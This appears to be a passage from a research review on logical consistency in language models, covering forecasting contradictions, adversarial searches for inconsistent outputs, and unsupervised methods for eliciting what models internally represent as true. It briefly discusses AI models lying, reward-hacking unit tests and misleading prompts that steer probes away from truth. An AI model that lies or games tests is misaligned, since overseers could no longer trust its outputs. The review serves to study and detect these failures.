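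Fluri and colleagues also told the models to work out the opposite question first and consider both together. GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. They saw this as slight evidence that fixing one kind of inconsistency need not fix others. However, when they repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4 improved on all three checks, so it remains unclear whether reducing one kind of inconsistency also reduces others.

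### Bail decisions

People may disagree about the right legal decision, and nobody can observe whether a suspect who stayed in jail would have reoffended if released. But most people would accept that a worse criminal record should never help someone get bail.

Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 real suspects from data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending. They created ten variants of each suspect, five with a better record and five with a worse one, for example by switching the charge between felony and misdemeanour or altering the number of previous offences. Age and sex stayed the same. GPT-3.5 then decided whether each person should get bail.

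The model's bail decisions became more lenient for 78 suspects, or 5%, when their record got worse. In 68 of these cases, one of the two answers was "undecided". Only three suspects went from a clear refusal to a clear approval. At a temperature of 0.5, 21 suspects had inconsistent decisions, and only one went from refusal to approval.

These rates are much lower than those for forecasting, probably because each case consisted of a few simple facts. A model could pass by applying a crude rule, such as refusing bail to everyone with more than two convictions, which would be consistent but not necessarily just. Fluri and colleagues argue that in real use it is unacceptable for even one defendant to be better off with more crimes.

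The researchers asked about bail rather than the risk of reoffending because the rule is more certain to hold for bail. Beyond some point, an extra offence could conceivably go with a lower risk of reoffending, though this is unlikely. Even then, it would be unfair to grant bail because of the extra offence.

### Searching for violations

As systems improve, testers may need to check a huge number of random inputs to find one serious failure. Fluri and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary algorithm to look for chess positions that Leela evaluated differently after a 180° rotation. The algorithm started with 1,000 random boards and kept those with the largest differences. It then swapped pieces between pairs of boards, made small random changes such as moving a piece to another square, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. It needed only Leela's evaluations, not access to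 its internal workings.

The reported benefit varies between versions of the paper. In one, differences above 0.5 occurred in 0.01% of positions with random search and 0.4% with the algorithm, a 40-fold increase. Another version gives 0.05% for random search and 0.2–0.5% for three runs of the algorithm, a 4- to 10-fold increase. The algorithm clearly helps, but the 40-fold figure may be optimistic.

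Access to a model's internals can make inconsistencies even easier to find. The researchers trained a BERT-based classifier to predict whether the facts of a case showed a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact changed the prediction only when the predicted probability was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact that the model attended to most reversed half of its predictions of no violation and 7% of its predictions of a violation.

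A low failure rate on random inputs therefore gives little assurance when someone is trying to make the system fail. A failure that affects one position in 10,000 will rarely affect an ordinary user, but an opponent who finds it can use it repeatedly. Simple strategies designed against strong Go programs have beaten them in this way. Finding a contradiction doesn't always let an opponent win, however. To exploit one of the random boards without pawns, an opponent would first have to steer a real game towards it. A lawyer who can choose how to word the facts of a case doesn't have this difficulty.

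### Forecasts that affect their own outcomes

The argument can fail when a forecast influences the event. Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts a 90% chance that a bank will fail, and customers rush to withdraw their money, which may make the forecast accurate. If the forecast had been 5%, customers might have stayed calm, and that forecast would have been accurate too. The two forecasts contradict each other, but either could be accurate if it were the one published. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle such cases.

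They also stress that a model could pass these checks and still be wrong or dangerous. In the forum post about the paper, they attributed GPT-4's contradictions to poor reasoning, not to lying. They expected contradictions to become rarer as models improved, but also to become a better sign of dishonesty, assuming a false story is harder to keep consistent than a true one.

### Newer models

The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest, but later models still fail similar checks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) had six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score chess positions. The two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, for at most 10.6% of each model's 500 pairs of rotated boards.

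Many of these failures came from misreading the board, which the models received as a string of letters and numbers. They often called legal rotated positions illegal, and in 818 answers they said one side had more than one king. Five of the six models also ran without reasoning. The test therefore measures how well the models read an unfamiliar position more than how well they judge it. They did much better with left-right reflections, where GPT-5.1 gave consistent scores to 73.2% of pairs.

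Forecasting has not become fully consistent either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions and related versions of them. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1, but the average squared gap from 1 was 0.047. A gap of about 22 percentage points on every question would produce that average, as could a small number of very large gaps. The figure cannot be compared directly with GPT-4's average gap of 10 points, because squaring gives more weight to large gaps and the questions were different. GPT-5.1 also searched separately for each question, so it may have found different evidence for an event than for its negation. The most recent models can be much more consistent when the prompt supplies the evidence, as Potash found with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

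A violation doesn't identify which answer is wrong, and an example from the same study illustrates why that matters. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the correct probabilities were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change made it less accurate.

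Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts. Moving them to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Having another language model reconcile them also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. The best method trained a model to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced violations by 82–90%, but its training used the outcomes of past events, so it still needed an answer key.

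## Ranking forecasters before the outcomes are known

A contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but people who rely on forecasts usually want to know which forecaster to trust. Normally they would wait for the outcomes and compute Brier scores, which takes too long when the questions concern the next decade. Testing a model on old questions doesn't help, because a ten-year forecast that could be graded today would cover events the model learned about in training.

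Paleka and colleagues proposed ranking forecasters by how badly they contradict themselves, which takes hours, instead of waiting years for outcomes. They tested this on questions with known outcomes by checking whether the most consistent forecasters were also the most accurate.

### Ten checks

Each of their checks applies a rule of probability to a set of two to four related questions:

| Check | Requirement |
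|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A have the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
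| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B) |

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses two simpler checks of this kind. One covers chains of thresholds, such as Bitcoin above $200,000 and above $220,000, and the other covers lists of outcomes where exactly one will happen.

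Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and had language models write 1,000 more from news articles. Articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to nearly every question based on them would be "yes". To balance the answers, the researchers had GPT-4o change key details, such as turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. A model with web access then looked up the answers, with an estimated error rate below 5%.

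GPT-4o also combined these questions into the sets that the checks require. Random combinations can be absurd, such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production, so a model rated how sensible each combination was. The researchers kept the 200 best of 2,000 for each check. Some odd combinations still passed this filter, such as a published question about whether the space industry will earn over $1 trillion a year if the Democrats win the House of Representatives.

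The instructions for the model that checked each set's logic include the example that "at least half of the world's population lives in Asia" does not imply "Asia has at least 3 billion residents", because the world's population might shrink.

### A metric based on a market maker

Andrews and Sarkar limit the trader's profit by capping the total stake. Paleka and colleagues instead treat the forecaster as a market maker, who changes the price as the trader buys or sells. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss. The violation metric V is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee across the set of questions.

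For an event with stated probability p and its negation with stated probability q, the metric is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If p and q sum to 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 and V is zero. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the expression is √0.2 + √0.3 ≈ 0.995, which gives V ≈ 0.01. The trader earns this by moving the two prices to about 45% and 55%:

| Outcome | Profit on the event | Profit on its negation | Total |
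|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −0.1065 | 0.1166 | 0.0101 |
| It does not happen | 0.0962 | −0.0861 | 0.0101 |

The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 misses 1 by the same amount, but V is about 0.057, almost six times as much. The metric gives larger values near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability is a large change in odds. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as a violation when V is at least 0.01.

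They also used a "frequentist" metric, which treats each forecast as an estimate from a limited number of simulated futures and measures how many standard deviations separate the answers from a consistent set.

### How consistency tracked accuracy

The forecasters were eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, most of them tested both with and without instructions to reason before answering. For some of the checks, the table shows the correlation between forecasters' average violation, measured by the trader's profit, and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

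| Check | Questions from platforms | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The frequentist metric gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

One reason for the differences may be that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten. It fails the other three, the "but" check and both conditional checks, because the arithmetic doesn't work (0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, for example). The conditional checks were also the best predictors of accuracy. Strong models did not always do well on the easier checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 52% of the negation checks on news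 questions, while GPT-4o-mini failed 43%.

The sample was small, with 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions, and many were variants of the same model. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation would need to be about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the −0.36 for negation is compatible with no relationship. The 0.92 is too high to be due to chance alone, but it is the highest of 40 correlations for individual checks, so a new set of forecasters would probably produce a lower figure.

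Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they found that the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations with the Brier score of 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. Combined consistency had a somewhat stronger correlation and needed no answer key. But if general ability explains most of the relationship, consistency could identify the stronger of two very different models without helping to determine whether a change to one model improved its forecasts.

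Other results are mixed. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return study, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. But Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

The prices the trader chooses are a consistent set of forecasts. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster, which generates a related question, asks a model both questions and returns the trader's price for the original. In the negation example, ArbitrageForecaster would answer 45% instead of 50%.

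The adjusted answers can still be inconsistent. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70% to three successive paraphrases of a question. Asked the first, ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two probabilities and answers about 55%. Asked the second, it combines the last two and answers about 65%. The researchers therefore applied the procedure repeatedly, up to four times. Using all ten checks at that depth would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tested only three, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The table gives the results on news questions after four rounds.

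| Check used for repair | Violation of that check | Violation of the conditional check | Average over ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved consistency on the check it targeted, but repairing negation more than doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Repairing negation and paraphrase together also worsened the Brier score, to 0.202. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

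The trader's guaranteed profit is compatible with this because it covers the two questions together. If the event happens, lowering its forecast from 50% to 45% makes that forecast less accurate, and the gain comes from the negated question, which the Brier score here leaves out. GPT-4o-mini may also have been worse at negated questions, in which case the repair introduced those errors into its better answers to the original questions.

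The other two repairs improved the Brier score, and the one based on expected evidence reduced the average violation of all ten checks. These runs were preliminary, and part of the gain may have come from averaging several answers to the same question. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten separate GPT-5.1 forecasts improved the Brier score by 6.6%, more than twice the gain from moving single forecasts to the nearest consistent set.

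### Questions that resolve in 2028

Paleka and colleagues also built a benchmark for which no answer key will exist until 2028. It contains 900 questions, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028, and 300 sets of questions for each of the ten checks. GPT-4o, when prompted to reason before answering, failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks, but only 7% of the consequence checks.

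A model can't have memorised the answers, even if it saw the questions in training, because the outcomes aren't known yet. Developers could still train a model specifically to pass the checks, so the researchers suggest that future versions keep some questions secret.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to forecast and then tested it with these checks. They trained it on about 50,000 questions from news articles, rewarding correct answers and well-judged confidence but not consistency. Their main text reports that consistency improved by 44% on the arbitrage metric and 19% on the frequentist one. Learning to forecast better can apparently make a model more consistent, even though ArbitrageForecaster could improve a model's consistency without improving its forecasts. Consistency may therefore be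 more useful for measuring forecasters than for improving them.

### Frontier agents and implausible forecasts

The forecasting company FutureSearch reports in a 2026 study, *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, that today's best agents (models with software that lets them search and read web pages) rarely fail plain logical checks, but it gives no failure rates. The claim fits Potash's results for the newest models better than it fits the frequent contradictions that Yuan and colleagues found in GPT-5.1.

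FutureSearch looks for a different kind of conflict, in which forecasts break no rule of probability but together imply something hard to believe. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

To find such conflicts, a language model reviews an agent's forecasts on related questions and revises them to fit a single view of the world. It works through the questions in date order so it can't use later ones to revise earlier ones. FutureSearch then measures how many percentage points the model moved the forecasts, averaged over all questions. A lower figure means the model found the agent's forecasts more consistent.

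The company tested nine agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The agents used Claude and GPT models, and some shared a model but differed in software or settings. They could search only a frozen copy of the web from before each outcome. The reviewer moved the forecasts of the most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, by 0.96 points per question, and those of the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, by 2.04 points. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between the measure and the Brier score was 0.85.

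Much of that correlation comes from the first- and last-place agents, on which the two rankings agree. Given that agreement, a correlation of 0.85 among all nine agents implies about 0.68 among the other seven, which could easily be chance. Accuracy doesn't separate those seven well either. Brier scores reliably distinguished 22 of the 36 pairs of agents, and the consistency measure distinguished 26. The extra distinctions are useful only if they reflect real differences in accuracy, which can't be checked for those pairs.

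Claude Opus 5's result is less certain than the others because its training data runs to May 2026, close to when the questions were set. FutureSearch's *evals* page describes several checks for leaked answers. For example, the model got none of five questions about events in May 2026 right, and its lead was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its training ended. FutureSearch found no leakage but could not rule out that more recent knowledge of the news helped the model's research.

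The reviewer's changes improved the average Brier score of each of the nine agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Leading agents score around 0.12 to 0.14 on this benchmark, so even the largest gain is about 2%. The average gain is small partly because most questions had no related questions to compare. On the forecasts that the reviewer changed, the gain averaged 0.0048. Agents whose forecasts moved more tended to gain more.

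FutureSearch has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a product that includes the same reviewing step, as announced in its *The shared world model behind every forecast*. The company also built the benchmark, ran the agents and scored them. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page lists results from the benchmark but takes them from FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) warns that a team can overfit a benchmark it repeatedly uses for development, so the company also enters public tournaments. It came second of 284 entrants in one of them in summer 2026, but that ranking does not show how much the reviewing step contributed.

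### Why plausibility is a weaker test

The true answers must satisfy a logical rule, but they can still seem implausible to a reviewer. If Russia had a serious dispute only with Austria, 8% and 7% could be excellent forecasts. A reviewer who thought in January 2022 that a full-scale invasion of Ukraine was absurd would have replaced accurate forecasts of it with worse ones.

The number of points moved therefore reflects both how far an agent's forecasts conflict with one another and how far they differ from the reviewer's beliefs. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, distance from its views will predict accuracy even for an agent whose forecasts are perfectly consistent. FutureSearch argues that when each forecast is reasonable on its own, coherence is most of what remains to get right. This could be true, but the study doesn't separate the two effects. One way to separate them would be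 to have the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the others. If the points moved still predicted accuracy just as well, consistency would not be the explanation. Repeating the study with reviewers from different companies would show how much the ranking depends on the reviewer's beliefs.

The same problem affects long-term forecasts. FutureSearch suggests that the measure could indicate which agents to trust on questions decades ahead, since it needs no outcomes. But the evidence comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months, where the reviewer's beliefs about the world were probably sound. Nobody has tested whether the reviewer's beliefs about the 2050s are sound.

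### Why one repair helped and the other did not

ArbitrageForecaster adjusts forecasts by a fixed formula that doesn't account for which answer is better supported. FutureSearch's reviewer can keep a well-supported forecast and change a weak one. In the Austria example, it would raise the 8% a little and cut the 7% a lot, which requires knowing something about Russia and Austria. FutureSearch's related questions also add new evidence, because an agent has researched each one separately, whereas ArbitrageForecaster only asks GPT-4o-mini again without search. Part of FutureSearch's gain may therefore come from the reviewer's knowledge and the extra research, with the inconsistency only showing where to apply them.

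The study by Yuan and colleagues supports this explanation. When their trained reviewer saw only the questions and probabilities, without the reasoning behind each forecast, its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as from the nearest consistent set. But judgement doesn't always help, as the untrained language model they tried made the forecasts less accurate.

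## Searching for true answers by consistency alone

The most successful repairs to inconsistent forecasts relied on past outcomes or a reviewer's knowledge. More ambitiously, some researchers assume that a model already represents internally which statements are true, and they search for that representation using only logical rules that true answers must satisfy.

### Contrast-consistent search

A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, even if its activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) contain the right answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find that answer without labels.

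The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so that one version is true and the other false. They record the model's activations on both versions. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", because otherwise the easiest difference to detect would be the last word. A linear probe then converts each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true.

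If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as the negation invariant requires. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. The second term is not enough alone either, since a probe could satisfy it by outputting 0 for everything. The whole loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

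A probe that labels every statement incorrectly has the same loss as a perfect probe. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever of the two labelings was more accurate, which requires knowing the answers. They suggest that conjunctions could, in principle, show which labeling is correct. A true statement joined to a false one by "and" is false, so the group in which the probe puts such combinations should be the false one.

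"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review is positive. Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one option. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The averages exclude one model that had already been trained on most of the data. These models are now old, and the figures matter mainly as the first evidence that the idea could work.

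Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the models were unaffected. The model whose accuracy fell may have imitated the errors while still representing the right answers internally, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt itself may have lowered its accuracy.

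Another result in the paper suggests that the consistency rule contributed little. A simpler method takes the difference between the two activations for each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It scored 70.1% without using the rule that probabilities must sum to 1.

### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any feature that divides the questions into two groups can satisfy the loss perfectly. Suppose one probe reports the truth, while another answers yes whenever a question begins with "Are":

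| Question | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | "Are" probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are whales fish? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is seven an even number? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe's two probabilities sum to 1 and one of them is zero, so both probes have a loss of zero, although the "Are" probe is right about only two of the four questions.

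Imperfect probes have the same problem. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 1.1, and the reversed probabilities, 0.1 and 0.8, add up to 0.9, so both pairs are 0.1 away from 1. Farquhar and colleagues show that reversing a probe's answers to any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, once a small correction to the loss makes its confidence term treat values near 0 and near 1 alike.

The proofs show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. A linear probe can use only what the activations contain in a simple form, and training tends to find the most prominent feature. The method would still work if that feature were truth, so the researchers tested what happens when a different feature is prominent.

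Researchers asked Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about film reviews, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of them identified the added word every time.

A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A probe trained on correct labels still worked, so the information about the review had not been lost. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions was less affected, but gave similar results once the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

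In another test, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who deliberately gives the wrong topic when a text is about a company. It included examples but never stated her opinion of the text in question. Although the probes differed only in their random starting values, almost half gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, while the others gave the right topic. The simpler unsupervised methods stayed accurate in this test.

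Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could have detected whether her word matched the prompt's last word, but that would not be knowledge about the review either. They also doubt that more logical rules would solve the problem, because a character's beliefs can be consistent too, and representing what different people believe is useful for predicting what they write.

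### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, combined logical rules with a test of whether a model's labels follow a single concept. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a collection of statements as true or false and then fine-tunes the model on its own labels. It gives a set of labels the score

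α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To compute mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other statements with their labels, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It then adds these up.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements, for which the table compares three possible sets of labels:

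| Statement | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | False | True |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | True | False |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True | True |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True | False | False |

None of these sets contains a contradiction. But set B favours honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so its labels are hard to predict from one another. Set C's labels are predictable from one another but reversed, and a pretrained model assigns them a lower probability than set A's because it has learned how people use words such as "harmless" and "true". ICM can therefore distinguish true from false, unlike the loss in contrast-consistent search.

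Checking every possible set of labels is infeasible, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight random labels and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a statement, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives for the pair and keep the best-scoring one.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. Otherwise accept it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

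Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor starting point. The separate step for contradictions is necessary because searching by score alone left many of them in place. With α = 50, the researchers' usual starting value, a contradiction lowers the score by less than a drop in one label's probability from 90% to 86% does.

The table shows accuracy on new examples after fine-tuning Llama models on different labels, with contrast-consistent search for comparison:

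| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

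On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that the model could not have learned from their labels. ICM's advantage over human labels on Alpaca is less impressive, because each training label came from one person, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four. A model trained with ICM was therefore better at predicting what most people would say than a model trained on single annotators' labels.

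Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on ICM labels and used its scores for answers to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as whichever mentioned the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems corresponds to that preference.

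### Which part of ICM does the work

Wen and colleagues attribute their results to mutual predictability. Removing the logical rules often left their best results unchanged, but it made the algorithm more likely to give every statement the same label, which happened almost every time on Alpaca.

Later experiments suggest that ICM does not need to optimise mutual predictability directly. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried bootstrapping, which takes less compute and uses a model's answers from one round as the examples in its next prompt. They corrected contradictions between rounds by keeping the answer the model was most confident in. This closed 83–100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. With fine-tuning, it closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap.

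Even a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap in prompting. The labels contain no information about the right answers, but the examples show the model what kind of task it is doing. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought the model within a percentage point of its score with correctly labelled ones, which left little room for a cleverer algorithm to improve it.

Bootstrapping may still increase mutual predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones. In the comments on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the forum post that announced ICM, the mentor of the follow-up project became more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential, and someone else replicating the work found that consistency mattered more. The best-supported explanation is that examples in the prompt draw out a concept the model already has, and simple logical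 rules keep its labels from going wrong.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original TruthfulQA test was not fully unsupervised, because its consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. The rule required the same label for London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of which are wrong answers. A model that recognised one of them as wrong could therefore label the others correctly without knowing anything about them.

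They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples, even though ICM's original researchers confirmed the settings. Someone without an answer key would not know when to stop. When the training data for the simpler methods grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, while the models' own labels mostly brought no gain or made performance collapse. Large amounts of correctly labelled data probably teach a model something new that its own labels can't.

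### Tests with misleading data

The standard benchmarks are unusually favourable to these methods. They contain similar numbers of true and false statements, every question has an answer, and truth is often the most prominent difference between the statements. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed each of these advantages in turn. It tested several kinds of probe and used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute.

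To make something more prominent than truth, they gave models a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem and added that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when its tense was changed. Naturally occurring features also misled most methods. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, these methods sorted the statements by whether they were left-wing or right-wing. Only some combinations of many probes avoided this.

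Unbalanced data matters because the most important failures are often rare. In one test, the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on sequences that were 99% or 100% safe. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method rated a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. No unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained on easy, correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

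Contrast-consistent search performed worse when every maths solution in the training data was correct, but when every solution was wrong, it performed at least as well as with balanced data. The second result is surprising because every "Yes" version is then false, so subtracting the average of the "Yes" versions should remove much of the difference between true and false.

The last test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. The researchers measured what share of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. A share of 50% would mean that scores for the two kinds of question varied equally around the same average. No method reached 60% without correct labels for the task, though some were good at the maths. The blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the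 Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, and that some other methods had only learned to tell maths from politics.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining unsupervised training with labelled examples from an easier task. Both sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on all three problems. The unsupervised probes also had some help, because the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". Those answers would not be available in real use, and a failure could go unnoticed.

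### Where the supervision comes from

If these methods use no labels, it is puzzling that they improve accuracy at all. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the supervision comes from pre-training. They use "coherence" in a special sense, for the probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers taken together. (The term elsewhere describes probabilities that fit a single distribution.)

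Their example concerns sauces. Suppose a model has learned these probabilities for what one person uses:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketchup on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Another sauce on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Mayonnaise is the least likely answer to either question on its own, at 30% compared with 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise for both is the most likely pair of answers, so it is the most coherent. It also has the shortest description, at about 1.7 bits in an efficient code compared with 2.5 bits for each of the others.

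Statisticians often prefer hypotheses with short descriptions because complicated ones can fit a set of examples by accident, a practice called regularisation. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this for sets of answers. If a set takes L bits to describe and someone has checked it against N randomly chosen correct labels, then with probability 1 − δ its true accuracy differs from its measured accuracy by at most

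√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 10 percentage points for a set that takes 100 bits and 32 points for one that takes 1,000.

The length of a description depends on which patterns the code treats as common. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best guarantee comes from the code that most closely matches how the correct answers arise. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest match available because it has learned from so much text. However, the guarantee is a lower limit on accuracy in unlucky cases. Other kinds of regularisation might do better on typical problems, and they did not compare their approach with these.

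The theorems also assume that some correct labels are available. To explain methods that use none, Qiu and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already reflects the examples it was trained on, so answers that fit the model should also fit those examples. This is a conjecture, which they support with a heuristic argument.

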